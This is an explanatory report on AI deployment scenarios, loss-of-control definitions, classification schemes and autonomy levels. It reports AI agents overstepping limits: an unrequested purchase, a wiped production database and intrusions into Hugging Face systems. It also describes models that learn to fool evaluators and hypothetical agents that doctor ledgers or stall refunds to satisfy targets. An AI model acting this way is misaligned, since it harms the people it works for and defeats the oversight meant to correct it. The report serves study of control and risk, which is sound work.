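# Deployment scenarios for advanced AI and what they mean for control and catastrophic risk

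## What a deployment scenario is and why it matters for control

Deployment means putting an AI system to use with real access to people, data or tools. A company that sets an unreleased model to work on its own code has deployed it, even though in everyday speech the word suggests a public launch. Researchers call this internal deployment. A deployment scenario describes who runs a system, who it works for, what access it has, which other systems it works alongside and who checks it. Two scenarios can involve the same model but differ in how much harm a mistake would do and who could correct it.

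The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by over 100 independent experts, names three conditions for a severe loss of control over AI. The systems would need capabilities that could undermine human control and a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people would have to deploy the systems somewhere that gives them the opportunity to do so. The first two conditions are properties of the model, but the opportunity comes from the deployment scenario, which whoever runs the system can change without retraining the model.

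### From model to agent

A language model by itself takes text in and puts text out. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software around it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides this software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs a loop. The model produces a plan for the task, and the harness turns the next step into an action, such as running a program or searching a database. The harness then feeds the outcome back to the model, which revises the plan, and the loop repeats. The scaffold supplies the particular tools and services, such as a memory or a web browser. Reid and colleagues call a system an agent only if it has this loop. They also caution that "planning" describes a pattern of output that people would call planning if a person had produced it, and implies nothing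 about understanding or intent.

The loop lets an agent try another approach when the first one fails. It also means that a single instruction can lead to a long series of actions that no person individually requested. Developers partly control how long the series runs before someone looks at it, because they can build checkpoints into the harness where the agent waits for approval. The same model can therefore have little autonomy in one product and a great deal in another.

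An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who may not be the person typing to it. For example, a bank's customer-service agent exchanges messages with customers but acts for the bank.

### Access, authority and the power to stop

An affordance is something a system is technically able to do in its setting, such as run code or reach the internet. A permission is something the people responsible have authorised it to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of a system that can open a social media site and read the posts but has no permission to publish any. A system may also have permission to publish but no connection to the site.

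Problems arise when a system's affordances exceed its permissions, because then little except its training holds it back. Stix and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's agent Operator. A user asked it only to find the cheapest option, but it bought the item, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before taking irreversible steps. If Operator had not had access to a means of payment, it could not have made the purchase, even with the same lapse in training.

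Oversight means that people can see and understand what a system does in time to intervene. Control is their power to direct, restrict, stop and correct it. An engineer who can read an agent's log but has no authority to stop the agent has oversight without control. Without oversight, control is only nominal, because a director who can shut the agent down but has no log of its actions cannot tell when to do so.

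*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that work on losing control often doesn't define what being in control would mean. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defence in Eurasia Review, offers a usable test, which is whether accountable people can prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside the system's authorised scope, within the time the mission requires. The test does not depend on what the system intended. The piece imagines a military logistics system whose operator withdraws its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but a second agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely.

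*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment as the challenge of making AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests, including those of their developers and deployers. A misaligned system pursues goals that its developer or principal did not intend. This can happen by accident. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Pistillo and colleagues regard alignment as unsolved because companies have no clear method for training models that reliably pursue the intended goals. Control is the fallback if alignment has failed without people knowing it.

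### When control counts as lost

Researchers disagree on what counts as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use the term only when nobody controls the AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition of their report referred to "no clear path to regaining control", which, as Stix and colleagues noted at the time, left it unclear whether the definition covered cases where recovery was possible but extremely costly. The new wording includes those cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response plans on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible", which is sensible because responders can help only where recovery remains possible.

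The United Nations' panel of 40 independent experts uses a broader definition. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the September announcement of its first thematic brief, treats control as lost when people cannot count on being able to steer an AI system that acts on its own, keep it within limits or shut it down. This definition has no condition about recovery, so it covers a system that staff stop only at the third attempt, because they could not stop it reliably. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the difference probably has more to do with purpose than with rival schools of thought, since the Safety Report's definition describes an extreme scenario and the panel's sets a threshold that an operator might cross on an ordinary working day.

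Whether loss of control occurred in 2026 depends on the definition. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The panel's definition covers this incident, and so does the computer scientist Stuart Russell's use of the term. Hindustan Times reported him saying in November that significant loss of control events are already happening. The Safety Report's definition fits much less well, because people halted the activity.

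Stix and colleagues deal with the disagreement by grading events into three degrees, based on their severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

| Degree | Harm and containment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience; people contain it easily | A coding system wiped an entire production database after an instruction to change nothing |
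| Bounded loss of control | Great damage; people can contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | In a published scenario, a system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and recovery is slow even after people pull systems offline |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal, permanent harm that nobody can contain | Human extinction |

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. They adjusted for inflation a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 assessment, in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies set the point where a cyberattack on data becomes a national-level event. They also reviewed 130 works on AI risk and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, only 12 of which were concrete enough for them to estimate the damage. Eight of the 12 were bounded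 loss of control, four were extinction, and none fell below the line, so they do not count deviations as loss of control, though they allow that some may be early warnings.

The scheme is handy, but its measurements are rough. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and for persistence, so their 12 scenarios cannot show what happens when the two differ, as with an agent that does little damage but that nobody manages to remove. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) restates the middle degree, bounded loss of control, as high severity with low persistence, which drops the difficulty of containment. Apollo has also used the term more loosely. Pistillo and colleagues call the incidents of 2026 "bounded", yet Scientific American described the disclosed damage at Hugging Face as limited, with several credentials and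 a limited set of internal datasets exposed. That disclosed damage is far below $1.4 billion, so the label makes sense only as a judgement about what such an event could have led to.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or the collapse of major institutions. It overlaps with loss of control, but either can occur without the other. A bounded loss of control that costs two billion dollars is a national emergency but not a catastrophe in this sense. If a government orders a massacre and its AI weapons obey perfectly, the result is a catastrophe even though the government never lost control. Existential catastrophes are a narrower category, covering only those that destroy humanity's long-term potential. Stix and colleagues use this category to mark the boundary of strict loss of control.

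Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Bengio and colleagues report that some find human extinction through AI plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a severe loss of control, as they define it. After the July incident, the UN panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now occurred together in a real system. Its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, nevertheless gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

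### The same flaw in four settings

Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct. Suppose a model has this kind of flaw, so that its incorrect work can pass inspection. The four hypothetical cases below all involve this same model.

As an adviser, the model can only give answers. Suppose a bookkeeper asks it why a small firm's accounts do not balance, and it gives a plausible but wrong explanation. At worst, she acts on it and the firm files incorrect accounts. She or the accountant who sees the figures next can prevent this by checking them, though people tend to miss errors that sound plausible.

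Now suppose the firm turns it into an agent, gives it passwords for the ledger and the bank account, and tells it to reconcile the books by Friday. The agent could pass inspection by altering entries until the totals agree. In doing so, it could delete records and perhaps send a payment without first having to convince a human. The firm's administrator can revoke the passwords and restore a backup, but only if somebody notices the problem, and the ledger they would check for signs of trouble balances.

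An accountancy company then runs a thousand copies, one for each client. The copies are prone to making the same mistake everywhere, whereas a thousand human bookkeepers would make different ones. If another copy checks the work, it is likely to miss the mistake too. The harm reaches a thousand firms, along with the banks and tax offices that rely on their accounts. The company can still switch everything off, but it has to learn of the problem from a sample, because no staff could read so much output. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, AI agents already produce far more work than people review. Pistillo and colleagues cite company figures showing that about 30,000 agents were working in research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50.

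Last, a tax authority adopts the model to assess returns and lets its assessments trigger demands and freeze accounts. A plausible error now has the force of law, and citizens cannot choose another tax authority. Ministers, courts and legislators all have the power to stop the system, but they tend to be slow, and an authority that has let its human assessors go cannot switch the system off without ceasing to collect tax. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions or other important functions that their control weakens, without any system resisting them. They concentrate on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, whereas *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control.

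Even the tax case falls well short of catastrophe. To cause one, the model would have to be closer to a system that many lives depend on, which is why Bengio and colleagues list the criticality of the surrounding systems alongside access and permissions. Knowing which institution uses a model says little about how critical those systems are. Stix and colleagues compare a military system that only scans and transliterates archival documents with one in active use for targeting, and only the second is in what they call a high-stakes deployment context.

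Stix and colleagues recommend acting on the deployment setting because researchers have not settled which capabilities would enable loss of control, or at what level. Meanwhile, an organisation can withhold affordances that the task does not need and keep each permission to the minimum. They concede that this approach has limits. Every restriction makes the system somewhat less useful, so there is commercial and strategic pressure to widen access. More capable systems might also persuade people to grant further permissions, or find ways round the barriers.

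### Five questions for every setting

The four cases differ along lines that recur wherever people put AI to work.

1. **Who instructs the system?** There may be one principal or several with different interests, and sometimes the instruction comes from another agent that passes work on.
2. **What can the system reach?** This covers its affordances and permissions, and also whatever lies one step further, such as a payment network behind a bank login.
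3. **Who checks it?** A checker may be an expert who reads everything, a team that reads samples, an outside authority or another model. Some checkers can stop the system and some can only report.
4. **How does the checking fail?** The output may come too fast or in too great a volume, the checker may share the flaw, the system may conceal what it did, or the people in charge may no longer be able to do without it.
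5. **How far can the harm spread before somebody stops it?** Much depends on whether one organisation governs all the interacting agents, several have agreed on common rules, or, as on the open internet, nobody has authority over the whole.

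## How researchers classify deployment scenarios

Researchers classify deployment scenarios differently depending on what they want to find out. This section covers four main schemes. The first is based on how many people and AI systems are involved, the second on who has authority over the agents, and the third on what the setting allows a system to do. The fourth, used in risk catalogues, is based on what causes a harm or what the harm is. Some divisions are narrower, such as the one between oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools, which describes how much a single system may do for its operator.

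To compare the schemes, suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to buy gloves, syringes and intravenous fluid. The agent reads the stock records, asks suppliers for quotes, negotiates prices and delivery dates, and places orders up to a spending limit without human approval. The suppliers also negotiate through agents. Reid and colleagues report that agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, within fixed limits. Walmart's suppliers still use human negotiators, but Reid and colleagues regard agents on both sides as a near-term extension.

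### Counting people and systems

Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* to help AI researchers see how their technical work might affect the risk of human extinction. They treat every use of AI as delegation, in which one or more people hand a task to one or more AI systems. They distinguish four types of delegation by whether there are one or several people and one or several AI systems, and each type's name lists the people first.

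In single/single delegation, one stakeholder relies on one system, as when a scientist asks an assistant to analyse some data. The difficulty is getting the system to do what the stakeholder wants. In single/multi delegation, one stakeholder relies on several systems, as when a company runs a fleet of agents. The systems can interfere with each other even though they serve the same stakeholder.

In multi/single delegation, several stakeholders share one system. For example, three countries might use one system to divide a river's water. Even if the system followed its instructions perfectly, the countries could still disagree about what those instructions should be. Multi/multi delegation combines both difficulties, and the hospital and its suppliers are an example of it.

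Critch and Krueger then combine each of the four cells with three human capacities. Comprehension is people's ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is their ability to convey what it should do, whether through code, training data or a typed request. Control is their ability to keep or regain command of a situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed. Critch and Krueger count shutting a system down as control, though it could be seen as an instruction, because it overrides all other instructions. Their definition of control is narrow and excludes directing a system, which falls under instruction.

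The hospital has these capacities to different degrees. Its staff can read their own agent's log but not those of the suppliers' agents. They can instruct their own agent and switch it off, but switching it off doesn't cancel an order that a supplier has already accepted. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation cannot reverse such a commitment alone. It needs the other side's cooperation, a contractual procedure or a court, all of which work at human speed.

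### Why solving the one-to-one case is not enough

When Critch and Krueger were writing, most technical research on catastrophic risk from AI concerned single/single delegation. Their own agenda also leans that way, with 12 of its 29 research directions in the single/single cell, four in multi/multi, and none for control in single/multi. This is partly because they expect discoveries about simple cases to help with complicated ones. But they argue that this help will not be enough, and that success with one person and one system would produce the harder case.

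Critch and Krueger argue that if researchers find a way for one person to delegate reliably to one powerful system, more people will soon want a say in its use, and there will be more such systems. They call this the multiplicity thesis. More people will want a say because outsiders will seek a share of a system so powerful, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. There will be more systems because the creators can make money by selling copies and rival groups will try to build their own.

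Even if every system obeys its own owner, interactions between systems can be dangerous. Critch and Krueger imagine that Group A deploys a powerful system to manage online machine-learning development, but the system lacks one key ability. Group B then publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and Group A's system learns of it and starts using it. The system becomes what they call prepotent, meaning that it transforms the world at least as much as humanity has and nobody can stop it. Neither group is solely responsible for developing the prepotent system, and nobody has coordinated an effort to make it safe.

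Optimists reply that people who already have obedient systems could coordinate by ordinary means, such as treaties. As evidence, Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, which banned the production of chlorofluorocarbons. It was ready in 1987, 14 years after scientists found that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. They also cite the Internet Engineering Task Force, which governs internet protocols without a formal hierarchy.

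They contrast this with the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing investors' trading algorithms, and with the First World War, when military tactics had not caught up with weapons such as the machine gun. They do not claim to know which view will prove right. They conclude that it is wise to prepare for multi/multi delegation in advance, and present this as a value judgement rather than a forecast.

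The disagreement is largely about how much time people would have to respond. Fourteen years was fast for a treaty but would be far too slow for agents that react to one another within seconds. The flash crash is closer in speed, but it involved narrow trading programs and came nowhere near threatening human survival. So the argument shows that solving the one-to-one problem would not by itself solve the many-to-many problem, but it does not show that the many-to-many case is likely to end in disaster.

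Developments since 2020 support part of the multiplicity thesis. Agents have multiplied, and companies can now buy them ready-made without any expertise of their own. But Reid and colleagues found in industry consultations for their August 2026 study that organisations rarely connected their agents to one another by design.

### Sorting by authority

Critch and Krueger's grid puts the hospital and its suppliers in the same cell whether they have a detailed contract or have never heard of each other. Reid and colleagues distinguish these cases by how much governance each pair of interacting agents shares. The pair that shares the least determines the system's tier.

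Under singular governance, one organisation sets every agent's goals and permissions and can inspect or stop any agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules on matters such as liability and disputes, but each governs only its own agents. Shared technical systems support the rules, for example by checking identities or enforcing a common message format. The participants may write the rules together, or a mediator such as an online marketplace may set them. Reid and colleagues compare this with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators, because both work within an international framework.

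In open environments, no single authority governs all the agents. Some may follow the same voluntary standards, but an organisation cannot assume that an unfamiliar agent does. Reid and colleagues advise treating any such agent as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

They use the least authority, rather than the average or the most common kind, because many failures arise from interactions between agents, not from a fault in any one of them. Suppose the hospital has twenty agents and only the purchasing agent deals with outsiders. The hospital can test the twenty together, but it needs the supplier's help to include the supplier's agent. If that agent sends false information or a malicious instruction, the purchasing agent may pass it on to the other nineteen. An average would hide this dependence on the supplier, because the hospital has authority over nearly everything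 else.

Reid and colleagues built the tiers to help organisations work out which safeguards they can apply themselves and which depend on other participants or on public infrastructure. Policymakers can use them to identify problems that no existing body can fix. The tier also affects what can go wrong. Miscoordination can occur inside one organisation, while conflict and collusion become more of a concern when the agents' owners have different interests.

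### When a customer sends an agent

A system can change tier even if the organisation running it changes nothing. Suppose an insurer builds a claims service for human customers. Every AI agent in it belongs to the insurer, so the system is under singular governance. If a customer then uses a personal AI agent to fill in a claim, the insurer's agents are interacting with one the insurer does not govern.

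The new tier is federated if the customer has logged in and accepted terms of use, and the insurer can rely on them to keep to those terms. It is open if the insurer doesn't know who the customer is or can't rely on them. The change matters because the insurer tested its service assuming that a person would be using it, and two agents may interact in ways the tests didn't cover. A separate entrance for agents would not solve this. Reid and colleagues note that an agent can use the human entrance without disclosing that it is an agent, and that capable agents increasingly get past the puzzles websites use to keep them out.

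This is hard to reconcile with their statement that an organisation enters a tier by choosing where to operate. The insurer never chose to deal with other people's agents. Both ideas can hold only if opening a service to the public counts as that choice, even if nobody at the company realised what it involved.

The hospital's system could go through all three tiers while using the same model. It is under singular governance while the suppliers employ human sales staff, and it becomes federated when they switch to agents that bargain under a standing contract. It enters an open environment if the purchasing agent searches the open web for an unknown seller during a shortage, or uses a price-comparison tool from a public directory where anyone's agent can list tools.

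The tiers do not show how serious a failure would be. An agent that buys printer paper could be in the same tier as one that buys intravenous fluid, and Reid and colleagues leave it to each organisation to weigh the possible harm. They also assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, which leaves out personal agents that deal only with each other.

### Sorting by context, affordances and permissions

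Stix and colleagues address the severity of failures more directly. They combine affordances and permissions with the deployment context, meaning the environment in which people use a system and their purpose in using it. They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there could reasonably be expected to have severe effects, and if features such as complexity or a lack of time to respond make the malfunction more likely to set off a chain of further failures. Malfunctions need not be more common in such a context.

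Stix and colleagues' initial list of high-stakes contexts consists of critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They took the first two from their review of published scenarios, with two concrete examples of each. They added AI research and development because of concern that AI could speed up its own development with harmful results. Four scenarios are a small basis for a list, and Stix and colleagues offer theirs only as a starting point.

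The scheme is meant to help people decide what to allow. For each affordance the task needs, the deployer considers every action it would make possible. For instance, a system that can create cloud accounts and manage their credentials could give itself more computing resources or wider access. For each permission, the deployer considers how much human oversight it would remove. A system permitted to run any code on a machine can do so without its user knowing. In a few contexts, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, Stix and colleagues would reject deployment whatever the benefits and safeguards.

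Not every hospital AI system is high-stakes, even though the European Union's cybersecurity directive, NIS-2, lists health among its highly critical sectors. An agent that buys printer paper could do little harm, but one that manages the only supply of intravenous fluid is probably high-stakes, because patients could suffer before staff found another source.

The hospital can then go through the agent's access item by item. The agent needs to read the stock records but not edit them. The hospital could let it accept a later delivery of gloves in return for a lower price, but not a later delivery of fluid. The grid and the tiers do not lead to safeguards this specific. But the hospital cannot restrict the suppliers' agents in the same way. Stix and colleagues advise deployers to look for failures that could spread across connected systems, but a hospital can see very little of what its suppliers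 run.

### Catalogues of causes and harms

Risk catalogues start with what might go wrong. In the largest one discussed here, *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks to clear up confusion over terms. "Privacy", for instance, may refer to a model leaking sensitive training data in one framework and to freedom from government surveillance in another.

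The MIT AI Risk Initiative's repository classifies risks in two ways. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy groups risks by the kind of harm, such as misinformation or malicious use. The repository's website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, lists seven domains and 24 subdomains.

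The causal taxonomy is of little use for comparing deployment scenarios because "after deployment" is a single category. It includes both a chatbot that gives bad advice and a military system that picks the wrong target. A further category, "other", covers cases that do not fit or that the original framework left unclear. Slattery and colleagues put 21% of the coded risks under "other" when classifying them by who or what caused them. They accept that many risks come from human decisions and AI behaviour together, and report that existing frameworks seldom explain how.

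The repository has an entry for multi-agent risks, but only 7% of the frameworks (about five of the 74) cover them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists multi-agent safety failures among the challenges in a 2024 research agenda by Anwar and colleagues. The 7% reflects how often people have written about the subject and doesn't show how likely or harmful such failures are. Slattery and colleagues take the low coverage as a sign that future frameworks may need to cover more.

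Risks involving the hospital's agent fall into several categories in the repository. If the agent misreads a delivery date and a ward runs short of fluid, the risk is unintentional, caused by an AI system, and arises after deployment. If a supplier's managers use their own agent to trick the hospital into overpaying, the cause is human and intentional, and the domain is malicious use. If the hospital's agent reveals confidential prices, the harm comes under privacy and security. These entries would be far apart, even though tighter limits on the hospital's agent might help with all three. A catalogue is still useful as a checklist, since a purchasing department thinking about prices may not have considered leaks.

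### The four schemes compared

| Scheme | Sorts by | Where the hospital's agent falls | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation grid, Critch and Krueger | Number of stakeholders and AI systems, and what people can understand, instruct and control | Multi/multi | An agent that obeys the hospital does not settle what happens between the hospital and its suppliers | Contracts, access, and the difference between two agents and two thousand |
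| Governance tiers, Reid and colleagues | The least authority that interacting agents have in common | Federated under a supply contract; open if it deals with unknown sellers | Which safeguards the hospital cannot apply alone | How much harm a failure would do |
| Context, affordances and permissions, Stix and colleagues | Environment and purpose, technical access, and authorisation | Probably high-stakes for intravenous fluid, but not for printer paper | Which access to withhold | What the suppliers' agents can do |
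| Risk repository, Slattery and colleagues | Cause and kind of harm | Several entries, depending on what goes wrong | Harms that the purchasing staff may have overlooked | Who runs the system and who could stop it |

The four schemes are compatible, and the hospital could reasonably use all of them. It would learn the most from the tiers and the review of access, because these show who has to act and what they can change. The grid is more useful to a researcher choosing a problem, and the repository is more useful to an auditor checking for gaps. None of the four describes the balance of power in the wider world, which may be unipolar (one system dominates) or multipolar (several hold comparable power).

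### Systems that straddle categories or move between them

One objection to all such schemes is that real systems don't stay in one category. Even counting the stakeholders or systems can be difficult. The hospital's finance director wants low prices, while its doctors want a supply that never runs out. Critch and Krueger would count the hospital as one stakeholder if it were organised well enough to pass for one person in its dealings with the AI system, but they leave open how to tell when an institution meets this standard. They also accept that the same collection of software can sometimes be viewed as either one system or several. Reid and colleagues have a similar difficulty, because they allow an "organisation" to be a whole business, a division or a team.

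How many stakeholders and systems researchers should count depends on what they are trying to find out. If the finance director and the doctors can both give the agent orders, they count as two stakeholders, since their orders may conflict. If a head of purchasing settles their differences first, one stakeholder is enough. A thousand copies of a bookkeeping agent are effectively one system if researchers are worried about a flaw that all the copies share, but many systems if they are worried about how the copies react to one another.

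A system that straddles tiers still gets a definite classification, because the link with the least shared authority determines its tier. But this rule is crude, since it puts a bank with 500 internal agents and one agent that deals with strangers in the same tier as a lone agent roaming the web. It helps to look at individual links as well, and Reid and colleagues describe the boundary that each link crosses as the central variable for governance. The bank can use the overall tier as a warning that trouble may come from outside, and the individual links to work out who could deal with it.

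Movement between categories is a more serious problem than straddling, because a classification can become wrong without anyone noticing. The multiplicity thesis is a prediction that systems will move, and the insurer's case shows how easily this can happen. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating their review at set intervals and whenever the risk profile changes. This works if people make the changes, but Reid and colleagues warn that some agents can extend their own reach while running, for example by opening a new channel or following a link that another agent supplies. An agent could move from a federated setting to an open one in the middle of a task, and reviewers on an annual schedule would find out months later.

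A technical limit works better against that kind of movement. The hospital could block its agent from contacting any seller outside an approved list until someone in purchasing agrees. This would slow the hospital down in a shortage, when the agent might otherwise have found a new supplier overnight. But a person would decide whether to deal with an unfamiliar seller before the hospital was committed to an order it could not cancel on its own.

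## One system working for one operator

The simplest deployment has one organisation, one AI system and one job. Critch and Krueger call this single/single delegation. No other agent bargains with the system or passes it work, so a failure has to start with the instruction, the system itself, the material it reads or the people who check it. Reid and colleagues, who study groups of agents, treat these single-agent failures as the baseline. They warn that governing even one agent is an unsolved problem, since researchers often disagree about how to describe its failures or judge how often they occur.

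Suppose the manager of an online shop instructs an AI system to handle refunds. The system reads a customer's message and the order record, works out what the shop owes and, if it has access to the payment account, pays. Someone at the shop can approve the payment before it goes out, interrupt the system while it works, or read the records afterwards, when the shop can only try to get back any money paid by mistake.

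### Oracle, genie, sovereign and tool

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished four forms of AI system by what each may do. He was thinking of hypothetical systems far more capable than people, but the forms also describe ordinary products.

An oracle answers questions. The shop's manager asks whether an order qualifies for a refund and makes any payment herself, so nothing happens without a human decision. This check fails if she can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Bostrom also worried that an oracle might shape its answers to serve a hidden agenda. As a partial remedy, he suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only if all of them agreed. Agreement would be weaker evidence that an answer was right if the oracles had learned the same mistake from similar training data.

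An AI system can cause harm just by giving bad advice. In March 2026 an employee at Meta followed mistaken technical advice that an AI agent had posted on an internal forum, which temporarily gave engineers access to company and user data they were not authorised to see. The agent had not changed any settings itself. The employee was the human check on its advice and did not catch the mistake.

A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. For example, the manager might tell it to clear the day's refund requests. She can review the command before she gives it and the result afterward, but she can't intervene in between unless the developer adds a way to do so. The typical failure is a result that satisfies the literal command but not the manager's intention. A genie could, for instance, clear the queue by refusing every refund. Bostrom considered a genie that previews the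 outcome before it acts, which helps only to the extent that the manager can understand the preview.

A sovereign has an open-ended mandate and doesn't wait for commands. The shop might tell it to keep customers happy and refund costs low, then leave it running for years. People can watch it, and perhaps shut it down, but the design doesn't require anyone to approve what it does. If the system finds that customers give up on refunds when replies are slow, it may delay replies for months before anyone connects the complaints with the savings. Bostrom thought that the difference between a genie and a sovereign would shrink as systems became more capable, because a powerful genie could do a great deal while carrying out a single command.

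A tool does not pursue a goal of its own. The shop's version might be a program that calculates the refund due under the shop's rules, while the manager decides when to run it and what to do with the figure. Bostrom doubted that tools would stay safe once they became highly capable. A tool that solves hard problems has to search for solutions that meet some criterion, and a powerful search may find one that meets it in a way nobody wanted.

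A single model can take more than one of these forms. A chat assistant that answers the manager's questions is an oracle, and it becomes a genie when she connects it to the payment account and tells it to deal with the queue.

### Why tools tend to become agents

If systems that only advise are easier to check, developers could build those and leave people to act on the advice. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something similar in 2012. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that these advisory tools would lose out to agents, which act on their own, for two reasons.

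The first reason is economic. A person who has to read and carry out every suggestion is slow and expensive, so a shop that lets its system pay refunds will answer customers faster than one that doesn't. The second reason is quality. A system that can act can also run a test, look up a missing fact or try a second approach when the first fails, so it may give better answers than a system that has to work from whatever it receives. On this view, even someone who wants only advice has a reason to prefer an agent.

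Some commercial evidence supports the first reason. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a setting in which the company's coding agent works without asking the user to approve each step. Among business customers who had adopted the agent, those using the setting submitted about 25% more finished code changes. But Anthropic sells the product, and the teams that switched the setting on may have been busier to begin with.

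Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track uncertainty, so when several theories fit the data, the answer would reflect the disagreement. Bengio and colleagues hope such a system could speed up research. It could also serve as a safeguard on an ordinary agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if the estimate was too high.

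This answers part of Branwen's argument, because a company could keep its useful agent and use the non-agentic system to check it. The proposal still depends on researchers building a system whose probabilities are trustworthy for actions unlike any in its data, and on people leaving that system non-agentic. Anyone with access to a very capable Scientist AI could be tempted to turn it into an agent by adding a harness and some tools.

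*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow with the amount of control a user hands over, and that every system should keep some human control. The paper does not object to all agents, so the argument about usefulness has less force against it. A shop, for example, could get most of the benefit from an agent that pays small refunds and asks a person about large ones.

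Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, are more permissive. They accept that the risks of full autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but see two possible exceptions. One is when the material is so complicated that a person who intervened would introduce errors. The other is when the agent works in a closed environment and can't affect the outside world, though this exception depends on how well the environment is sealed.

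### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement. They distinguish it from capability, since a developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, and from agency, which depends on what the agent can do. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unattended has high autonomy and low agency.

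Their scale has five levels, named after the role that remains for the user. The refund examples here are illustrative.

| Level and user's role | How the shop's agent works | What the user can still do | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The manager handles each request and asks the agent for help | Direct all the work and approve any action | She trusts a wrong suggestion |
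| 2. Collaborator | They divide the requests between them | Edit the plan or take over the agent's part | She loses track of what the agent is doing |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for her views | Comment, pause the work, ask for changes | The agent asks too late or about the wrong things |
| 4. Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action is consequential | Approve or refuse | She approves without reading, or the agent misjudges what is consequential |
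| 5. Observer | The agent handles everything | Read the log and use an emergency off-switch | She notices too late |

Even agents at level 1 carry some risk. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales of autonomy, notes that people may rely on them too much. Levels 4 and 5 may also differ less in risk than they seem to. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money alone with one that needs a user's approval, and argue that the two carry similar risks if approval takes only a quick click.

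They suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent operates. Testers would first have the agent attempt its tasks alone, and an agent that has to wait for approval would get stuck. They would then add a little more human help in each round until the agent succeeded, and the kind of help it needed would indicate its level. A new tool or a different environment would require a new certificate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the five levels for companies assessing agents they build for themselves.

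A level describes how the designers intended an agent to behave, and the agent may not behave that way. Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator at level 2, where user and agent are supposed to communicate often, but Operator made its unrequested purchase without asking the user.

### How much people supervise in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions.

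Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in if something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't show that someone was watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and in another 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

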